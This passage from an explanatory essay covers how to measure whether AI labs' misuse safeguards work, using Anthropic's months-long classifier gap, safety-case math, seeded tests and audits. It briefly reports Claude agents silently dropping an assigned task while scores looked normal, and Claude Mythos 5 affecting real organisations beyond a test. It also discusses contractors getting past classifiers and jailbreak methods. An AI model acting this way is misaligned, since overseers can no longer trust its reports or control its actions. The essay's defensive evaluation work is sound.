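The gap was an accidental version of the removal test. Anthropic had switched off a safeguard without realizing or announcing it, and found no resulting harm. That is weak evidence that the classifiers were unnecessary, since so few people try to build biological weapons that eleven months without harm would be likely with or without them. Meanwhile, an attack became easier for anyone who could get a contractor job, and the time to detect one rose from seconds to as much as eleven months. The classifiers therefore pass the test, but on these platforms they gave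 Anthropic only false reassurance, because it believed they were running.

The public received that reassurance too. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has since corrected that rating to low, and wrote that the discovery of the gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

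Anthropic had already found a second problem on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

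### What activity counts reward

Companies often describe their safeguards with activity totals, such as requests blocked or accounts banned. These totals can rise while protection gets worse. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, a detector with 78 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate produced about 100,800 flags. If its recall fell to 50 percent and its false-positive rate doubled, it would produce about 200,500 flags but catch 280 fewer harmful conversations.

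The number of refusals and bans can also fall because a safeguard works. If attackers give up, the company has fewer requests to refuse and fewer accounts to ban. A manager whose bonus rose with those numbers would have little reason to fix an oversensitive classifier or keep banned users from coming back.

Reports of child abuse material are as hard to interpret as bans. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the second half of 2025, and sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Each report may help an investigation, but the increase can't show whether Claude became safer.

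A count of zero is just as ambiguous. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the attackers. Fable had also been public for less than three months by the end of the period covered, and Anthropic published only its most notable cases.

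People who watch a number may also stop looking at the work behind it. In one Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents was assigned to find new kinds of training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent grew uncomfortable, decided only to refine existing methods, and said so in the agents' shared notebook. Others did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and staff discovered the change three days later, when someone opened the notebook because progress seemed slow. A misuse team that tracks only its weekly bans could miss a similar change in what its reviewers or software do.

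Counting disclosed failures creates the opposite incentive, because a company that looks for gaps and publishes them appears worse than one that never looks. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

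### Who can discover the problem

When a visible refusal is security theater, any user can show this by finding the refused information with one search. When Fable declined to give its own answer to "What is protein?", a journalist could publish the example and other users could check it.

The contractors had no such clue. Anyone who asked an ordinary question got an ordinary answer, as they would have with the classifiers running. Someone who got help with a weapon would have had no reason to complain.

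Outside reviewers can also miss a monitor that isn't working if they see only the company's description of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers a different part of the August report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Invisible monitoring can remain security theater until someone tests the system itself. In May 2025, Anthropic could have used a contractor account to send one request that it knew the classifiers should block, and the response would have exposed the gap that day.

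## How labs can measure effectiveness

A single test message can reveal that a classifier is switched off, but not how often it works when it is on or how long a patient attacker needs to get past it. A company has to decide what its safeguards are meant to achieve before it can measure those things.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sets out a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute drew on its own evaluations of several developers' safeguards.

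The first step is to state a requirement for the safeguards. A usage policy might say that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model, but a company could publish that rule without having any safeguards. The institute recommends turning the rule into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. The company should also state its assumptions and which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Stopping an amateur is much easier than stopping a state's hackers, so evidence that safeguards work against one is of little use in judging how well they work against the other.

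Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, stop attackers from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time, and companies may find them the easiest to neglect.

The third step is to gather evidence, which can come from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts, or software that searches for successful attacks. The institute also wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

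A company can rerun a fixed test after every update, but real attackers can think of attacks it doesn't include, so Pramod and colleagues expect its results to overstate safety. Red teams can invent new attacks, but they have less time than the world's attackers combined. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests making up for this by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening their thresholds. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

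In the fourth step, the developer plans regular retesting, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that its safeguards meet the requirement. The institute recommends showing this justification to outsiders who can criticise it, and possibly publishing a redacted version.

The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough, so a company could follow all of them and still meet only a very weak requirement. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk. Companies would also report false-positive rates on harmless prompts, so that none could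 get a good score by blocking everything.

### From red-team hours to risk

A lab that wants to base decisions on its tests needs to know what result is good enough for a given level of risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one approach, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which might be measured in deaths or financial losses per year.

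The example covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause harm by one particular route. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer has gotten answered after each hour. Partial answers count as fractions, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).

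When a red teamer would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time instead of banning them, because repeated bans would slow the test down. A second red team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust this estimate for methods the testers can't legally use.

The developer also has to show that its red team is a fair substitute for real attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice and who are paid large sums for getting past the safeguards. Testers should not own shares in the company, since they would then benefit from a reassuring result.

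An "uplift model" then estimates how many attackers the extra time would put off. For any scenario, the expected harm per year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

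Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If an attacker needs r answers, can use Q of them per day, and spends E(r) days getting past the safeguards, the total time is

r/Q + E(r)

Suppose that ten novices a year attempt an attack, and that each needs 100 answers from the assistant and can use two a day. Without safeguards, each would need 50 days. If the red team's results suggest that safeguards add 150 days, each would need 200 days. Suppose also that 40 percent would keep going for 50 days but only 5 percent for 200, and that everyone who keeps going succeeds. Safeguards would then cut the number of successful attacks from 4 a year to 0.5. If 2 percent would have succeeded without any AI by working for a year, 0.2 of those attacks would have happened anyway, and the safeguarded assistant adds the other 0.3.

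The red team measures only part of this. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' patience. If 10 percent of the novices, rather than 5 percent, would keep trying for 200 days, the estimate of attacks the assistant adds would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 a year, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally better than having no model.

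After launch, red teamers keep looking for weaknesses, including jailbreaks for sale on the dark web, and the developer commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. But the simulation assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if it spread widely online.

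Like Greenblatt's proposal, this approach works poorly when a few answers can cause serious harm, because the developer may not have time to respond. It also leaves out skilled and well-funded groups, such as states and criminal organisations, so a developer that relied on it would need a separate argument about them.

The argument also depends on the safeguards staying in place. As evidence that they will, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and the low chance that an outsider could remove the safeguards. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows that a company can also turn off its own safeguards by mistake.

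### What to measure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations help a company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. They test whether the model responds well to a given input. The company also needs to measure what happens outside the model, including what its monitors miss and what banned users do next.

| Question | Measure |
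|---|---|
| Do the safeguards stop harmful help? | Share of harmful test requests that the model answers and no monitor flags in time to stop |
| How hard is it to get past them? | Time and money a red team needs to complete a harmful task |
| Do they run everywhere? | Share of traffic that each safeguard checks, for each product and type of customer |
| How quickly does the company respond? | Time from the first harmful request to action that stops the misuse |
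| Do bans last? | Share of banned operators who regain access within, say, 90 days |
| What do honest users lose? | Share of legitimate users who face mistaken blocks or bans, and the work this costs them |

The first measure counts requests that the model answers and the monitor misses, because a monitor can score well by flagging what the model already refuses. But the result depends heavily on the wording of the test requests. If no blunt requests get through and 40 percent of indirect ones do, the rate is 4 percent when one test request in ten is indirect and 20 percent when half are. A company should therefore report the rate for each kind of wording separately. This measure also doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone, or what an attacker could build by combining them.

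Attacker time is misleading if it includes only the people who succeed. The 50-hour average from Anthropic's public challenge leaves out everyone who gave up. Reporting the share of testers who had succeeded after 10, 50 and 100 hours would be more informative. Even this measures only the time needed to discover a jailbreak, which the next person may be able to copy in a minute. The hypothetical developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets once they are cheap enough for a novice. Tracking those prices would give a company another estimate of what an attack costs, although the best jailbreaks may never go on sale.

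A classifier with 99.9 percent coverage of a billion exchanges still leaves a million unchecked, and they may all come from one platform. The total number of exchanges should come from billing or computing records, since a safeguard's own logs may leave out traffic that never reached it. Labs should also measure coverage separately for each safeguard, because a classifier can check a zero-retention customer's requests one at a time even if the company can't search for patterns across them. A safeguard with full coverage may still fail to detect misuse.

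A company can measure response time only for the cases it finds, so better monitoring can raise the average. Suppose it stops ten scams after one day each, then improves its monitoring and finds ten more that have each been running for 180 days. Its average response time rises from 1 day to about 90. The average also depends on the starting point, because counting from the first alert instead of the first harmful request leaves out the time before the monitor detected the misuse.

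For misuse that takes place within one conversation, messages are a better unit than days. Pramod and colleagues divide a monitor's recall into three parts:

recall = early flags + timely flags + late flags

A company should report the timely share separately.

A low rate of return after bans can mean that banned users have given up, or that the company doesn't recognise them when they return, as with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. A company can check its figures by paying testers to try to return after a ban, as in the safety case. This test measures how hard it is to return, but not how many banned users want to or how many have moved to a competitor.

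Measuring false positives per request can understate the burden on honest users. At a rate of 0.05 percent, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests a month has a 63 percent chance of at least one mistaken block, if each request carries the same independent risk. In practice, virologists will be blocked far more often than poets. Companies should therefore count affected users by profession where they can, and ask them how much work they lost to each block. These measures would still miss people who stopped using the service or never sent their requests.

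### Reviewing random conversations

Several of these measures depend on knowing how much misuse the monitors miss. Labs can estimate this most directly by having people read a random sample of conversations that no monitor flagged. If 5 of 1,000 sampled conversations are spam, then about 0.5 percent of all unflagged conversations are probably spam.

Rare misuse is much harder to estimate this way. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a detector with 78 percent recall missed 220 harmful ones, or about one in every 45,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those unflagged conversations at random would have an 80 percent chance of finding no harmful ones, a result that would be statistically compatible with almost 3,000 missed cases. To find ten, reviewers would have to read about 450,000 conversations, which would take 15,000 hours at two minutes each.

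Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. If 100,000 of these conversations contained half of the 220 missed cases, a random tenth would contain about 11, and multiplying by ten would give an estimate of about 110 for that group. The company would still need to sample the low-scoring conversations, because a monitor can give misuse a very low score.

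A company can also have a strong model read everything and have people check what it flags. Anthropic reviewed the contractor traffic this way, but staff read none of the unflagged transcripts. Reading a random sample of them would have helped show how much the model missed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and one who sees a single conversation may not recognise it as part of a larger project. Sampling whole accounts would help, but a stranger would then read weeks of someone's private conversations without any reason to suspect them. Companies could limit this intrusion by removing names and restricting who can do the reviews.

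### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, staff put a case they already know is harmful through the live system to see whether the safeguard responds. This way, they don't have to search millions of ordinary conversations for an example.

If a monitor misses a share p of such cases, its chance of catching all of n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1 percent of cases has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of catching all 300 cases in a test. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to catch them all. Zero misses in 300 trials therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1 percent. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials without a miss would only rule out miss rates above roughly 10 percent. A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

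This limit applies only to cases like those tested. A company that seeded 300 blunt requests would not learn whether it catches the indirect ones that Karne's monitors often missed. The trials also have to be reasonably independent, because 300 paraphrases of five requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

Staff should send test cases from ordinary accounts and through every product, so that they test the system attackers face. Reviewers who handle alerts should not know which cases are tests, though someone has to be able to stop a fictional plot from being reported to the police. Staff can also choose requests whose answers they already have, so that a failure doesn't create new dangerous material.

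Seeded accounts can also test how a company responds to misuse. If a tester begins a fake scam on Monday morning, the company knows exactly when the misuse started and can measure how long it takes someone to review the alert and ban the account. The tester can then try to come back, to see whether the ban keeps them out. The main problem with response times from real cases is that they leave out misuse nobody noticed, but a company can count the seeded tests it missed.

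### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A company can do something similar with two detectors that check the same traffic.

Suppose that people confirm 200 harmful cases found by detector A and 150 found by detector B, and that 100 of these are the same. B found half of A's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases. Its 150 cases would then be half of the total, which makes the total 300:

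estimated total = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

Together, the detectors found 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different cases, so they missed about 50 of the estimated 300. A's estimated recall is 200 out of 300, or 67 percent.

The calculation assumes that whether A catches a case is unrelated to whether B does. If both tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is too low. Suppose there were another 100 cases, all worded so indirectly that neither detector could catch them. The detectors would produce the same counts, and the company would still estimate 50 missed cases when the real number was 150.

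Anthropic's comparison of self-assessment with a stronger classifier resembles this method, but its 78 percent figure measures only agreement between the two, so it cannot go directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A company that confirmed and counted such cases could start to estimate how much the other methods miss.

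The second detector should be as different from the first as possible, and it doesn't have to be software. A company could treat outside tips, such as the one about the fake Kenyan posts, as a detector and record how many of the cases they reveal its own monitors had already flagged. Tips are also biased toward operations that outsiders can see, so they may miss a person privately asking about a pathogen.

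### Testing deterrence

These methods can't detect attacks that people decided not to attempt, so they don't measure deterrence. To measure it, a company can randomly show users different warnings and compare what they do next.

For example, when a company blocks requests for phishing emails, it could show some users the usual refusal and others the same refusal with a warning that reviewers may check their accounts. It would then count how many users in each group made another harmful request within 30 days. If 20 percent did so after the usual refusal, the company would need about 6,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 18 percent among those who saw the warning. A large company could probably find that many attempts at fraud, but not at biological weapons.

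Fewer flags in the warned group could mean that the warning deterred people or that some of them learned to hide their intentions. To check for concealment, the company could review random samples from both groups equally closely, without telling the reviewers who had seen the warning. It should also look for linked accounts, though it would still miss people who moved to another company unless several companies ran the trial together or compared results.

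Labs can use the same design to test when to notify users of a ban. A lab might tell one group of banned spammers immediately and another a few days later, while blocking harmful answers to both groups. If the delayed group took longer to get past the safeguards with new accounts, that would support the argument for delay. Public announcements are harder to test because users talk to each other, so a lab might introduce them in some countries before others.

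A trial like this must not remove protection against serious harm, so every group should keep the existing blocks, and only what the company tells people should vary. The company also shouldn't threaten to involve the police when it doesn't intend to, or test frightening messages on people who may be in a crisis. Since most users won't know they are in a trial, an independent ethics committee should approve it first and be able to stop it.

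The company should also measure legitimate use in both groups, because some people in the trial will have done nothing wrong. A warning that cuts phishing by a tenth but drives away security teachers may not be worth using. The results could also improve the uplift model, which currently relies on experts to guess how long attackers will persist and treats time as the only thing that discourages them.

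### Anthropic's release pause

These judgements now affect when labs release models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

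CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop conflates this with a separate decision to delay training the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve security and alignment, so the six weeks are not a deadline for the classifiers.

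Amodei describes a relative standard, under which a more capable model needs better classifiers. He does not specify a recall, a false-positive rate or a number of red-team hours, or name the kinds of misuse on which the classifiers fell short. Anthropic's older policy also described its standard in words. Before deploying a sufficiently dangerous model, Anthropic had to judge whether its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced regular reports that quantify the risk from its models.

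In April, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if its policy does not require it, so the pause does not necessarily mean that a model crossed a written limit. This lets the company act on unforeseen problems, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict when Anthropic will pause or what would end a pause.

Written limits can change too. One of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons of these kinds. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. It may have had a good reason for the change, which it made to match the threat it is most worried about.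 But a reader told only that the models were below the threshold would not know it had changed.

The pause has a commercial cost, which makes it more convincing than a promise. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. These moves show effort, but they don't show whether the classifiers have improved.

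A testable standard might require that no more than one in twenty skilled testers completes a harmful task within 100 hours, that the model answers and monitoring misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests in any wording, and that the safeguards mistakenly block no more than 2 percent of working biologists in a month. These numbers are illustrative, and a company might reasonably keep its own secret from attackers. But it could give them to an outside evaluator before testing, so that it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

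Amodei would like the law to require something similar. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". To enforce this, a regulator would need a way to decide how much safety and security must improve for a given gain in capability. If Anthropic resumes releases without publishing a figure, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its classifiers improved or it lowered its standard.

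## What auditors can check

Anyone with an account can test a refusal by sending a request and reading the reply, and others can repeat the test. Logging, review queues and most account enforcement run on the company's internal systems, so only someone with inside access can test them properly.

An outsider could open an account, ask for help with a scam and wait for a ban. A ban would show that the company had noticed. Without one, the outsider couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed the conversation, no reviewer had opened the alert, or the company was delaying the ban while it looked for linked accounts.

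Even refusals are harder to test than they look, because companies don't treat all accounts alike. For example, a tester who sends 500 harmful requests from one account may measure Anthropic's stricter filters for repeat offenders instead of the filters a new attacker would face.

### What outsiders have tested

The UK AI Security Institute has attacked Anthropic's classifiers with boundary-point jailbreaking, which relies on feedback that ordinary attackers can often see. Other outside tests leave out the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. These results are important evidence about the model, but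 they can't show whether a classifier would have stopped a customer who asked for the same attack.

Anthropic also runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses in its classifiers. A valid report proves that a weakness exists and gives staff something to fix. A month without reports is harder to interpret, because the classifiers may be strong or the rewards may be too small. Bounty hunters have little reason to investigate whether anyone reads the alerts, since they can't see the queue.

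Outside evaluators who test Claude through the API use zero data retention when they are eligible for it. This keeps their test questions out of Anthropic's storage. But offline monitoring needs stored conversations, so tests done this way can't show whether it works.

### The access each claim requires

| Claim | What an auditor needs | What limits access |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers run on all traffic | Settings for every product, a history of changes, and traffic totals | Attackers could use the thresholds and triggers |
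| The monitors catch most misuse | Random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | Users' privacy, and contracts that prevent storage |
| Staff act on alerts | Seeded tests, staffing records, and the time each alert waited | Privacy of staff and users, and the need to keep tests secret from reviewers |
| Bans keep people out | Records of linked accounts, and permission to try to return after a ban | Methods of linking accounts work less well once attackers know them |
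| The company fixes its failures | Incident records, including unpublished ones | Weaknesses that are still open, and customers' confidential details |

An auditor examining Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 would have learned from their settings, but not from their design alone, that they were off on the contractor platforms.

A single visit can miss a short failure. A test on a random day has a 92 percent chance of falling within the gap if a safeguard is off for eleven months of the year, but only about a 4 percent chance if it is off for two weeks. The auditor therefore also needs the history of changes to the settings, or must test throughout the year.

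The auditor should choose which conversations to read, because the company might pick cases its monitors handled well. To protect users, the auditor could read unflagged conversations on the company's premises, with the names removed, and take away only the counts. If the company doesn't store a customer's conversations, the auditor can't sample them afterwards and would have to rely on seeded tests.

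Auditors can use staffing records to disprove some claims about monitoring without reading private conversations. Suppose a company says that people review every alert, and its monitors produce 2,000 alerts a day. At two minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work, which would take ten reviewers working seven hours a day. Three reviewers could read fewer than a third of the alerts.

### METR's reviews

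METR's recent reviews of AI companies mostly concern dangers other than misuse by customers. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, the danger that models pursue harmful aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

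They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review concerned the behaviour of Anthropic's models, not how well Anthropic catches a user who asks for ransomware. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the risk report treats chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat. But two of the review's lessons also apply to misuse. A company with poor safeguards may still have suffered little harm because few people could cause it. Published evidence can also make monitoring look better than it does to someone who has seen the unpublished evidence.

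The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report. Reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning. In May, for example, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But such reviewers can easily miss a monitor that isn't working.

Auditors can look for weaknesses in a monitoring system by testing it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's system in a pilot exercise. An auditor could test misuse monitors in much the same way.

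Preparing for an audit can also expose problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

### What public reports reveal

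Most customers have to rely on what companies publish. Anthropic's transparency page lists its outside testers, its bounties and its certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This is evidence that the company has procedures, but it could have a certified procedure for reviewing alerts and still review them three weeks late.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, is more demanding on paper, requiring many services to report on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rates of their automated tools. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. Its overview describes classifiers, image matching and action against accounts, but gives no detection or error rates. The data is in separate templates, and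 Anthropic says their format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

An error rate based on a company's moderation decisions would help show how often it wrongly acts against users, but it would not count misuse the company never noticed, because there was no decision to check.

The reporting period also overlaps with eight months of the gap in classifier coverage on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The overview is about Claude.ai, so it did not misdescribe those platforms, but a careful reader in February 2026 would not have learned from it that classifiers were off elsewhere in the company.

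Other companies publish different kinds of evidence, which makes them hard to compare.

| Company | Evidence it or its researchers have published | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Totals for bans, appeals and reversals; block rates in its own tests; an account of the contractor gap | How much misuse its monitors miss and how quickly staff respond |
| OpenAI | Descriptions of its safeguards; case studies of operations it has disrupted | How many similar operations it misses |
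| Google | Error rates for probes that look for cyberattack requests | How well the live system works and what happens after a flag |

Google's error rates are the most precise of these, but they come from a study of prompts, not from an audit of the whole service. OpenAI's case studies show how real misuse works, but OpenAI chose the cases. This evidence doesn't show which company has the best safeguards.

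### What the rules require

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that included a commitment to outside auditing. In December they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

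*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check this behaviour thoroughly without testing how the company responds to a customer who wants malware.

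California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to check whether their safeguards work. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and describe outside evaluators' role in assessing each new frontier model. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about these risks.

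The law does not require an independent audit, and it applies mainly to disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most fraud falls well below those thresholds, so a company could comply even if its scam monitors did very little.

The company also writes the framework that the state enforces. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 is separate from its voluntary safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Internal arrangements can also matter for misuse, as the contractor gap showed.

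The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring proof that safeguards work. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and demand access to a model to evaluate it. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act also calls for safeguards that resist jailbreaks and, in many cases, for outside evaluators.

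Attacking a model tests its refusals and classifiers but not necessarily what happens after an alert. The Act sets no minimum recall for account monitoring and no deadline for reviewing a flagged conversation. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large.

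### Keeping details secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor would need. Besides the triggers and thresholds, a company might want to hide its response times, because a scammer who knew that alerts went unanswered for three weeks would know how long an account was likely to last. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information, such as details of how the company trains its models, is commercially sensitive.

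Anthropic lets outside evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are an improvement on those for the misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely, although it made no redactions.

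METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss, but the table shows them how much of it there is.

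METR could also publish its disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

Redactions don't have to be so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, it left out no redacted information important to its conclusions.

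Auditors of misuse safeguards could probably publish quite a lot. An auditor might report that it had planted 300 test cases across five products and that staff had failed to respond to 12 of them within a week. That would be useful to customers and give attackers little help, as long as the auditor left out the wording of the requests and which product had failed. If a weakness had not been fixed, the auditor could wait a set period before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

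Access alone doesn't make an auditor independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Auditors who want to be invited back may also soften their criticism. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If a second auditor could run the same seeded tests, a lenient first audit would be easier to spot.

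Governments, which don't depend on AI companies for income, could do confidential audits instead, but the public may learn even less from those audits. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the US government decided to keep its evaluation methods private. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. A government tester could find a monitor that doesn't work and get the company to fix it, and customers who had relied on that monitor might never find out.
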